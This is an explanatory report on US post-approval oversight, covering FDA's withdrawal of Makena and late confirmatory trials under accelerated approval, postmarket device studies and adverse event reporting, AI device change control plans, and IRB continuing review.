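The company's filing caused little of the delay before the hearing. The company requested a hearing nine days after FDA proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020, and had submitted its evidence by December 4. FDA did not grant the hearing until August 18, 2021. Disputes over documents, the choice of committee members and the wording of the committee's questions took up the next 14 months, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023). Celia Witten, a senior official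 in FDA's biologics centre, ran the hearing.

AMAG Pharmaceuticals had good financial reason to defend Makena. It had bought the drug for $675 million in 2014 and sold more than $1 billion worth before the trial failed. Covis then acquired AMAG and continued the defence. Doctors responded to the trial before FDA withdrew the approval. Covis reported at the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45 percent since the trial was published.

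### The company's case and FDA's replies

The first advisory committee FDA consulted, in October 2019, voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The seven who voted against it preferred to keep Makena on the market and require another trial. By AMAG's count, they included five of the six members who practised obstetrics. Three years later, a committee drawn largely from obstetrics voted 15 to 0 that the confirmatory trial had not verified a benefit to babies, which Covis had already conceded. The committee also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena reduced preterm births, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during a new trial.

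Most of the argument at the hearing was about why the second trial had failed. Covis said that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first, which took place entirely in the United States. The women in the two trials differed in race, education, marital status and substance use, and Covis argued that so few in the second trial's placebo group gave birth early that the trial was too small to show an effect. FDA's staff agreed that the women differed but found no sign that this explained the result. In the first trial, the drug's apparent effect had not depended on race or on how early the previous baby had come. In the second, none of the subgroups chosen in advance benefited. One committee member added that if the trial had merely been too small, its results should still have leaned towards a benefit, and they did not.

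Covis then proposed to keep Makena on the market for a narrower group of women at especially high risk. It had found an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 of the trial's 1,708 women, using a new measure, the time from joining the trial to delivery, capped at 35 weeks of pregnancy. FDA's staff objected that the company had chosen both the subgroup and the measure after seeing the data, and that the measure treated a stillbirth or miscarriage like a live birth. Anyone who divides a failed trial into enough subgroups will find one that seems to benefit by chance. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating", meaning that the result still needed testing in another trial, so it was a weak reason to keep selling the drug.

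Covis also offered to run that trial, and cited surveys suggesting that women would join more readily if Makena stayed on the market. FDA's staff estimated that another trial would take at least ten years, which would have left the drug on sale for more than 20 years before anyone knew whether it worked. Most committee members thought that recruitment would be harder with the drug on sale. The patient representative said that if a trial offered her only a chance of getting Makena, "I would find a way to get it". Witten agreed, and pointed out that the randomized trial Covis proposed would again measure only the timing of births, so it would not have confirmed a benefit to babies.

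Some of Covis's arguments were about fairness and safety. Preterm birth is a particular problem among Black women, and Makena was the only approved drug for preventing it. Covis said that if FDA withdrew the drug, pharmacies might mix their own versions under looser manufacturing standards. Witten replied that an ineffective drug does not help the women who most need an effective one, and may discourage companies from developing one that works. Makena also had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions. She thought nobody could predict whether pharmacies would make more or less of the drug.

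FDA had the stronger argument on the evidence. The failed trial did not prove that Makena never works, as several committee members who voted for withdrawal pointed out, but the rule for accelerated approval places the burden of proof on the company, and Covis had not met it.

On March 7, 2023, Covis offered to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let current patients finish treatment and to use up its stock. FDA refused, and on April 6 it withdrew the approvals of Makena and eight generic versions, effective immediately. *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention* (Perrone, 2023) reported that FDA had never formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs themselves once FDA made its intention clear.

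Loss of leverage explains the last two and a half years much better than reluctance to admit a mistake, because the FDA centre that had approved Makena was the one arguing for its removal. In 2009 or 2010, FDA could have kept Makena off the market by withholding approval. By 2020, it had to win a case against a company that kept selling the drug throughout.

### How late the trials are

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) reviewed the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 through 2025, excluding vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60 percent of cases, 26 percent were still awaiting a result, and 14 percent had been withdrawn. Manufacturers had requested 92 percent of the withdrawals, so a contest like the one over Makena is rare. The more common problem is the wait for the confirmatory trial.

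Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, compared the timing of confirmatory trials with the deadlines FDA and the companies had agreed on, for approvals from January 2012 through July 2021. The median time allowed was 3.5 years. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had been completed or had reached their deadlines, and 54 of these were late. For 27 of the late trials, the company had met its obligation or FDA had released it from it, a median of one year after the deadline. Three had ended with the company withdrawing the approved use, and 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

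Of the 84 cancer trials, 39 were late, compared with 15 of the 16 trials for other diseases. But 14 of those 16 were for blood disorders, so we can infer little from them about other fields. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for the delays. Some were surely unavoidable, but the researchers noted that manufacturers face few consequences whether or not a delay is avoidable.

In an earlier review, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were incomplete and past their original completion dates.

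### Trials already running at approval

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications (approved uses of a drug) that had received accelerated approval from 1992 through 2022 and full approval by August 2024. The median time to full approval was 2.78 years for the 81 indications whose confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years for the 21 whose trial had not started. Adding 30 indications that had ended in withdrawal raised the medians to 2.98 and 5.98 years.

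Part of this gap comes from when the trials start. If two trials each take five years, and one starts two years before approval and the other a year after, the first will finish three years after approval and the second six. Starting earlier still helps patients, who spend less time taking an unproven drug. But finishing sooner after approval does not show that companies work harder on trials they have already begun.

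The gap may also reflect differences between the drugs. Drugs that performed well in their first trials reached full approval in a median of 2.37 years, compared with 3.81 for those with a low initial benefit. Drugs with a boxed warning took 4.61 years, and those without one took 2.90. A company with a strong drug may start its confirmatory trial early because it expects to succeed, and the trial may finish early because a large benefit shows up sooner. Tibau and colleagues compared one factor at a time, so they could not separate the effect of an early start from the effect of a better drug.

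The figures also exclude 34 indications that had been neither fully approved nor withdrawn. Some of these were recent, and others may have had stalled trials. If the stalled trials had mostly started late, the true gap is wider than the figures suggest. If recent approvals more often had a trial already running, the gap may be exaggerated, because only those whose trials finished quickly could appear in the data. An early start very probably helps, but the time saved may not be exactly 2.8 years.

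Makena's confirmatory trial began 15 months before approval and still took almost eight years after approval to finish, so it matters how many patients have enrolled by the time FDA decides.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which became law on December 29, 2022, too late to apply to Makena. FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. It can set enrolment targets and other milestones, and can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, instead of once a year.

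The first of these powers matters most, because FDA can use it while it can still withhold approval, which gives the company a reason to recruit patients quickly. Recruitment is harder after approval, because a patient who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to risk receiving a placebo. Recruitment can also stall when FDA leaves an ordinary safety study until after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that by autumn 2025, four years after FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, the drug's safety study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients.

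FDA explained how it intends to use the power in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document that binds neither FDA nor companies. A trial generally counts as under way if it meets three conditions:

- it has a realistic completion date that allows for diligent work;
- the company's progress and plans give FDA enough assurance that the trial will finish on time;
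- patients have begun to enrol.

FDA generally intends to withhold accelerated approval until the trial meets this standard. If the agency expects recruitment to be especially difficult once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that must wait for an event such as an outbreak.

FDA had been both strict and lenient with companies before the draft appeared. *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence"* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) describes two decisions from early 2024. In March, FDA refused to approve Regeneron's odronextamab for two kinds of lymphoma because only a preliminary safety stage of the confirmatory trial had begun. In February, it had approved Amtagvi, a melanoma treatment, when the company had randomly assigned five of a planned 670 patients and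 opened 10 of 120 planned sites. If five patients are enough, the requirement adds little protection against a trial like Makena's.

FDA also had some of this leverage before Congress wrote it into law. In November 2022, ADC Therapeutics announced that it would delay its application for a lymphoma drug because FDA had strongly advised it to have the confirmatory trial well under way, and ideally fully enrolled, before applying. FDORA turned such advice into a condition that FDA can openly enforce.

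Stricter conditions make patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to work, and most do. A small company may also need income from sales to pay for its research. The director of FDA's drug centre made that argument in 2016 for approving eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In its January 2025 review of 24 accelerated approvals, the HHS Office of Inspector General raised concerns about three, those of eteplirsen, Makena and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The inspectors had deliberately included ten drugs that interviewees had called concerning, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often FDA goes wrong.

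Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 and had still not shown a benefit eight years after approval. By then, FDA had approved three similar drugs based on the same early measure. Eteplirsen's unconfirmed approval had lowered the standard of evidence for these drugs. The clinical reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

Aducanumab left the market without FDA ordering its withdrawal. In 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug and end its confirmatory trial. An insurer can have leverage after approval that FDA lacks, because it decides every year what it will pay for.

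FDORA also required FDA to set up an internal council to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent. The council met twice in 2023, and FDA's report on its work that year was one page long. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that FDA define which applications must go to the council, but FDA disagreed, and the office closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. FDA carried out the office's other recommendation, which was to keep proper records of its meetings with companies.

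### Withdrawals since Makena

Pink Sheet reported that FDA used the new withdrawal procedure for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug whose maker appealed against removal. Pepaxto lost its approval in February 2024, three years after gaining it, according to FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals. That was much faster than Makena's withdrawal, but one case is not enough to tell how much of the difference is due to FDORA. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar Craven interviewed in 2023, expected even the new procedure to be lengthy.

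FDA then withdrew no accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in 2025. The next withdrawal, in April 2026, was of Xpovio's approval for lymphoma, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). The pause might mean that fewer trials failed, or that FDA was slower to act on those that did. Not every recent setback for a company reflects the new powers, either. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo dropped an application for accelerated approval of a lung cancer drug for reasons unrelated to the timing of a confirmatory trial. FDA had indicated that their data were too weak, as Fidler (2026) reported in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*.

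FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer 110 days after the announcement that a trial had failed, while the same stage took four years with Makena. According to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026), Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced the failure on June 12, 2026. In the trial of 724 patients, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. In August the company said it would ask FDA to remove this use from the label, and FDA withdrew the approval on September 30.

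Jazz cooperated, and it had less to lose than Covis, because Zepzelca remained approved as a maintenance treatment for the same cancer. But FDA had granted the original approval in June 2020, and doctors had prescribed the drug for six years before the result came. Withdrawing the approval as soon as the result came would have shortened its use by less than four months.

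## Medical devices on the market

FDA lets most new medical devices onto the US market because they resemble older ones. The maker of a new surgical drill, for example, must show that it has the same intended use as a drill already on sale and is as safe and effective. This route is called clearance, and FDA cleared more than 2,500 devices in 2014. That year it approved about 25 devices through a stricter process for the highest-risk products, such as implantable pacemakers. Makers of these products must supply evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. FDA approved another four devices for rare conditions. These counts come from *Medical Devices* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

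FDA has three main ways to learn how a device performs in use. It can order a study when it approves a device, but not when it clears one. It can issue a Section 522 order, which requires the manufacturer to study a device that FDA has cleared or that is already on sale. It also receives reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers and hospitals. The first method did not apply to about 99 percent of the devices that FDA let onto the market in 2014, so their follow-up depended on the other two.

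### Studies ordered at approval

GAO used FDA's tracking data to check the status of each study as of February 2015. GAO included studies that FDA had ordered at approval since January 2007 and studies it had ordered under Section 522 since May 2008. FDA had not tracked either kind consistently before those dates.

| Status in February 2015 | Ordered at approval | Section 522 orders |
|---|---|---|
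| Completed | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing, adequate progress | 182 (58%) | 21 (5%) |
| Ongoing, delayed | 43 (14%) | 19 (5%) |
| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |
| Total | 313 | 392 |

The studies ordered at approval were going fairly well. Of the 225 still under way, 19 percent were delayed, and completed studies had taken three years on average. The 19 percent figure makes progress look slightly better than it was, because FDA also counted progress as adequate when a study was less than six months old and had no agreed plan yet. New studies make the figures for drugs look better in the same way.

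More than half of these studies concerned heart devices. Since 2008, for instance, FDA has required manufacturers to study every new implantable defibrillator lead, the wire that carries an electric shock to the heart. They must collect data on at least 1,000 patients for five years. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 leads failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

FDA officials told GAO that a key reason for delay was difficulty enrolling patients. Surgeons can implant a device that is on sale without joining a study, and joining means extra reporting. Patients get the same device either way, so neither group has much to gain by taking part. Fear of getting a placebo, which can hold back drug trials, matters less because only 22 of the 313 studies were randomized trials and most followed patients over time. FDA has suggested that manufacturers hire someone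 to recruit patients, or lower the device's price so that it can compete with conventional treatments.

Another solution is to use existing data. Almost a third of the studies drew on a registry, a standing database of patients who have a particular device or condition. Using a registry should make recruitment easier, although GAO did not report whether the registry studies finished sooner.

### Hip implants, surgical mesh and "inactive" studies

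The Section 522 figures look far worse, with 88 percent of the orders inactive. Most of the orders concerned two groups of implants, and the 88 percent is partly due to how FDA handled them.

Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which both the ball and the socket are metal, reached the market through clearance. Safety concerns arose later, including that metal particles might be damaging bone and tissue. In May 2011 FDA ordered the manufacturers to study the implants. It issued 176 such orders for orthopaedic devices that year, after none the year before. On January 3, 2012, it issued 109 orders for surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic disorders, following concerns that included severe pain.

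A manufacturer with several models can receive a separate order for each. GAO gives the example of a company with 22 orders for different metal-on-metal implants. If FDA agrees, the company can run one study that covers them all. FDA then classes the other 21 orders as inactive, even though the study includes those models too. The 344 inactive orders were of four kinds:

- 108 had become part of another study;
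- 95 had ended because the study was no longer relevant, for example because the manufacturer had changed the use in question;
- 12 had ended because the manufacturer had answered the question with public data;
- 129 fell under "other", which includes devices no longer on sale, devices awaiting a redesign and questions that a separate study was due to answer.

The 108 merged orders depended on just 13 studies. If all 13 were still running or complete, 156 of the 392 orders were covered by an ongoing or finished study, and another 12 had been answered with public data. Together that is 43 percent of the orders, a much better result than the 12 percent that were not "inactive".

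The other 224 orders are harder to judge. A manufacturer that stops selling a device instead of studying it at least stops exposing new patients to it, but hip implants and mesh remain in the people who already have them. According to FDA officials, the manufacturer must do the study if it starts selling the device again. If it doesn't, existing patients may never learn the risk that the study was meant to measure. GAO's status figures do not separate hips and mesh from other devices, so they do not show how often patients were left in this position.

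Nearly half of the 40 studies still under way were delayed. FDA had ordered the delayed studies an average of four years earlier, although it can normally require only three years of surveillance. Some had no approved plan more than six months after the order. In draft guidance, FDA proposed treating a manufacturer as noncompliant if it had no approved plan after 12 months. The device could then count as "misbranded", a violation of federal law.

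Record-keeping has become a strength of this system. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* describes automated tracking of when manufacturers' reports are due, and a public database of the orders, with updates every Sunday. FDA's drug staff, by contrast, still kept lists of due reports by hand in 2016.

### Late reports of harm

Studies cover few devices, so FDA relies heavily on passive reporting, in which it waits for others to report harm. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) sets out who must report. Manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer and need not report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report if they wish.

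Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of the reports in FDA's public database of device adverse events, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The system therefore depends on companies to supply evidence against their own products. They have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days for some urgent ones.

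In a study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues tested how well manufacturers keep to the 30-day limit. They examined 4,432,548 initial reports that FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

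| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16 percent of those with usable dates, demonstrably missed the deadline. Two thirds of these late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's summary opens with a higher figure of over 1.2 million, but more than half of those reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

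Manufacturers were late less often when reporting the most serious events. About 7 percent of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But late reports were more common for high-risk devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent were late for high-risk devices, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk ones.

Three companies sent 54.8 percent of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent). This concentration suggests that FDA could eliminate much of the late reporting by dealing with a few firms. The shares do not show which company was least punctual, because large companies probably file many reports of every kind.

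Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, 7 percent of the total. Its manufacturer had sent a steady number of reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Anyone watching the monthly totals would have seen the strongest warning only after the recall had begun.

Everhart and colleagues could not determine why reports were late. A manufacturer may withhold bad news or may need time to check what happened, though the rules allow neither as a reason for missing the deadline. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because of disintegrating foam. According to MedTech Dive, a newspaper investigation found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports of harm before notifying FDA.

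FDA can respond to late reports with measures ranging from warning letters to product seizures and criminal prosecution. Everhart and colleagues want it to use these powers, because weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to believe that FDA will tolerate lateness. The concentration of late reports supports their view that manufacturers can report on time.

### The reports outside the public database

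For two decades FDA also let some manufacturers report harm in reports that outsiders could not see. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 1997, manufacturers could apply to send quarterly summaries of a device's well-known risks instead of individual reports. FDA granted 108 such exemptions. Jeff Shuren, then director of FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the programme was meant to let staff review familiar problems efficiently and concentrate on new ones.

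This was a reasonable way to save staff time, because a reviewer learns little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault. But the summaries went into an internal repository instead of MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers search for signs of danger. In March 2019 KFF Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. The incidents involved about 100 devices, many of them implants or common surgical tools. Manufacturers still had to report deaths to MAUDE, but not serious injuries.

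FDA had already begun to phase out the programme. In 2017 it revoked many exemptions and told the remaining manufacturers to file a public quarterly report of total events. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported that FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018. FDA ended the programme in June 2019, revoking the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, and published the old data.

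*FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, from ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, put the number of hidden reports at more than 6 million. ICIJ had earlier shown that breast implant makers used summary reporting for thousands of apparent injuries. Later FDA disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000.

FDA had deliberately chosen a lighter form of review for these reports, whereas it had neglected finished drug studies in the 1990s. But outsiders lost the chance to notice a pattern that FDA's staff had missed, or to see that a known injury was more common than they thought. The old summaries are still not in MAUDE, and FDA's *MDR Data Files* offers them as separate downloads, so a researcher who searches only MAUDE will count too few injuries for those years.

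The programme's successor is narrower. Manufacturers may still report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which appear in MAUDE, but they must report every death and serious injury individually.

### Searching records for harm

Even if reports were on time and public, they would not show how many people use the device. A thousand injuries would be alarming among 5,000 patients but much less so among 5 million. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) noted that most monitoring programmes had no reliable figure for the number of users.

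In active surveillance, analysts search health records and insurance claims for everyone who received a device, rather than waiting for reports of problems. They count how many of these patients later needed another operation or returned to hospital, and can compare that rate with the rate for similar devices. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has used its records this way to identify devices that surgeons have to replace or repair unusually often.

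Congress told FDA in 2012 to build such a system for devices, five years after doing so for drugs. FDA funded a coordinating centre in 2016, and by July 2021 the centre had a working data network. Each hospital group keeps its patients' records and runs the analysis on its own computers, sharing only the totals. In 2023 the centre hired a contractor to prepare for surveillance of the first two kinds of device. One was the duodenoscope, a flexible tube for viewing the small intestine, with a known infection problem. The other was equipment for removing gallbladders, such as surgical robots.

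According to GAO, FDA planned to have those two devices and the records of at least 10 million patients in the system by December 2024. The agency then planned to add four devices and another 10 million patients in each of the next two years, and to reach at least 18 devices by the fifth year. By April 2024, only one organisation had agreed to supply data.

FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the device centre as still "standing up" a programme that monitors safety across 20 million lives. That matches the number of patients planned for the end of 2025. But the plan also included six devices by then and ten by the end of 2026, and the annual report gives no count of devices. The 20 million are people whose records are in the system, and most have probably never had a procedure involving a duodenoscope or a robot. FDA regulates more than 264,000 devices, so the programme would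 monitor very few of them even if it kept to its plan.

Two practical obstacles have slowed the work. First, medical records often do not identify the device. An insurance claim may show that a patient received a new hip but not which model. FDA requires manufacturers to put an identifying code on most devices, but it cannot make hospitals copy the code into a patient's record or a bill. The coordinating centre's pilot projects that lacked the codes took much longer to find the right patients, and some struggled to find enough.

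Money is the other obstacle. FDA estimated that the system would cost $8 million a year. It planned to spend $5 million from its existing budget and asked Congress for the other $3 million for 2024, but did not get it. FDA estimated that each organisation supplying data would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year, so the missing $3 million would have paid for three to five of them. FDA's seven old databases of harm reports, which covered drugs, food and other products as well as devices, cost about $37 million a year to run. FDA began replacing them with a single database in March 2026 and planned to include device reports by the end of May. The replacement should make reports easier to search, but it does not require manufacturers to send them any sooner.

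Device companies pay fees to FDA, but federal law directs these mainly to the review of new products. In the 2022 negotiations, FDA proposed spending some of the money on surveillance after approval, but the industry did not agree. Drug companies' fees have supported such work since 2002. In August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that industry leaders broadly supported a new agreement for 2028 to 2032, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on safety after approval. FDA's published minutes of the negotiations show that the new agreement mostly continues the current one, so active surveillance will probably keep competing for money from FDA's general budget.

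The fee agreements also set deadlines for reviewing new devices. FDA's annual report shows the agency on track to meet all nine of these targets for 2025, but active surveillance, which Congress ordered in 2012, was still being set up. This contrast shows how money and deadlines pull an agency's effort towards approval.

### AI devices that change after clearance

The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 devices that use AI. Follow-up is harder for these devices because the manufacturer can change the software after doctors and patients have started using it. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA review. A company that wants to retrain its software every few months would have to keep applying for review or leave a worse version in use.

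A predetermined change control plan offers a way round this. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, in the same act that reformed accelerated approval. The manufacturer submits the plan with its device application. In its guidance, FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

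Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, then release the new version only if, on a fixed set of test scans, it finds at least as many strokes as the old one with no more false alarms. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

Such a plan lets FDA influence later changes while it can still refuse the application, much as the 2022 law does for confirmatory trials. It also gives inspectors a written standard for checking what the company did. But the manufacturer runs the tests, and the plan's value depends on how well FDA guesses which changes will matter. The plan also covers only changes to the software, and performance can drift for other reasons. For example, the same program may make more mistakes after a hospital buys a different scanner or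 starts treating different patients.

Reports of harm do little to reveal such mistakes. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million reports on medical devices from 2015 through 2019, or about 1 in 24,000, were for devices consisting of software. That count includes software without AI and excludes software built into other equipment. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices and found that manufacturers had often left four important fields blank or written "no information" in them.

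The problem categories also fit AI devices poorly. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted reports by an international set of problem codes that puts AI systems and ordinary programs in a single top-level category. An analyst using that category alone cannot tell a bad prediction from a program crash.

The small number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because harm from AI devices can be hard to recognise. A broken hip implant causes pain and leads to an operation, but a doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan may never learn that the software was at fault, and so never report it. Finding such errors would require comparing the software's readings with the illnesses patients turned out to have, and knowing which version produced each reading.

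## Repeat review of approved research on people

An IRB's approval of riskier research on people expires, unlike FDA's approval of a drug or device. It lasts at most a year, and the research must stop if the board has not renewed it by then. Researchers nearly always do stop, but it is much less clear that anyone looks closely at a study before renewing its approval.

### One study from approval to expiry

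Congress required institutional review boards (IRBs) for much federally funded research in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Under the Common Rule, the regulations that most federal agencies now share, an IRB must have at least five members, including at least one with mainly scientific interests, one with mainly nonscientific interests, and one with no other tie to the institution. The members read the study plan, the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers, then judge whether the likely benefits justify the risks, whether participants will understand those risks, and whether the researchers are choosing participants fairly.

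This hypothetical example draws on several universities' procedures, which differ. On April 1, a university hospital's full IRB gives one year's approval to a trial of a new blood pressure drug. It could set a shorter period if the risks were high. During the year, the researcher must ask the IRB before changing the study and must report serious, unexpected harms.

The University of Oregon asks researchers to request renewal at least 45 days before their approval expires (*Continuing Review*). At UConn Health, the institutional review board's electronic system sends them automatic reminders (2018). The researcher reports how many people have joined the study, what harms they have suffered and what has changed. If the board still finds the risks acceptable, it renews the approval for up to another year.

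Under the rules in the University of Louisville's *Continue a Study*, if a researcher forgets to renew a study's approval, the approval ends at 11:59 p.m. on the expiry date. After that, the researcher may not enrol anyone, see current participants for research purposes or analyse data that identifies them.

Suppose 30 patients are taking the drug, and stopping it suddenly would be dangerous for some of them. The IRB can let those patients continue if that is in their best interests. Under the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *IRB Policy 7.6 Continuing Review* (2024), only an IRB chair may give this permission. No new patients can join in the meantime. If the researcher still does not renew, the IRB may close the study.

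Federal regulations allow no grace period when approval expires, and the research must stop even if the researcher sent everything on time and the IRB was late. The rule therefore puts nearly all the pressure on the researcher, and an IRB loses nothing by renewing a study after a quick glance.

### How closely IRBs looked

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) gives the fullest account of what IRBs did at renewal. Inspectors spoke to representatives of about 75 IRBs, visited six at large academic medical centres and attended meetings. They concluded that reviews of approved research were often "hurried and superficial". At one meeting, members approved several yearly renewals in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour session, relying on what staff and one assigned member had read beforehand.

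Committees rushed because their agendas were so long. At the centres the inspectors visited, an average meeting covered 18 new studies, 43 changes to approved studies, 21 reports of harm and 9 expedited reviews, which one or two members can carry out on behalf of the committee. That makes 91 items in about 150 minutes, or less than two minutes each. New studies must have taken longer, leaving even less time for the rest. The number of new studies had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years. Members were volunteers, and their hospitals wanted them to spend more time on work that brought in money.

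New applications also took attention away from old approvals at FDA, but the follow-up studies there had no deadline. Renewals of research on people did have a deadline, and committees still left them until the end of the meeting, so an expiry date can make a committee vote on a study without making its members read the material.

IRBs also had trouble using the reports of harm that reached them during the year. One received about 200 a month. The reports seldom included the number of patients in the trial, so members could not work out a rate of harm. An official who looked back over two meetings counted 53 reports, none of which had led to any change.

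Members rarely visited researchers to see how they obtained consent or whether they followed the approved plan. Some objected to such checks on principle. One said, "Our job is to ensure human-subject protections upfront; we are not watchdogs." Trust between committees and researchers is valuable, as the inspectors acknowledged, but it can leave problems undetected. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four experimental devices, the inspectors had found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites they visited. In one case, researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the IRB had approved, which a yearly form filled in by the researcher is unlikely to reveal.

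The inspectors drew this evidence from interviews and visits. They did not count how many renewals were hurried, and they said they were not claiming widespread abuse. But many IRB members told them that yearly reviews were unproductive unless a problem was already apparent, and people who believe that are unlikely to spend long on the reviews.

### Missed renewals at Veterans Affairs hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system and has counted missed renewals since 2010. Compliance officers at each hospital, who work independently of its researchers, audit every study on people once every three years, checking up to three years of records. *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs* (Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks, 2015) reports the first three years of results.

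| Audit year | Studies needing continuing review | Approval lapsed | Work continued regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,606 | 97 (6.0%) | 2 |
| 2011 | 2,942 | 208 (7.1%) | 6 |
| 2012 | 3,411 | 209 (6.1%) | 4 |

Researchers continued without permission in 12 of the 514 studies whose approval had lapsed, or about 2 percent. The published figure is lower, at 0.1 to 0.2 percent, because Tsan and colleagues divided by all the studies that needed review, including those that had not lapsed. By either measure, nearly all researchers obeyed the rule to stop, though some probably had little work left to stop. The lapse rate of 6 to 7 percent also overstates the problem, since an audit could cover two or three renewals of the same study.

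Researchers at the same hospitals have not always complied as well in animal studies, which committees must also review every year after approval. In 2012, researchers kept working on 25 of the 53 animal studies whose review had lapsed (47 percent), according to *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* (Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen, 2016). By 2015, that had fallen to 2 of 27. The VA had been giving hospitals their own results each year, which may have helped.

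Giving hospitals their results did not reduce missed renewals of approval for studies on people. Tsan and Nguyen (2015) found in *Lapse in Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Approval* that the rate of missed renewals stayed between 6 and 7 percent through 2013. Over the same period, the share of research staff without an approved description of their duties fell from 7.7 percent to 0.7 percent. In an average year, about 60 percent of hospitals missed no renewals, while about 20 percent had rates above 10 percent. Ten hospitals exceeded 10 percent in at least three of the four years.

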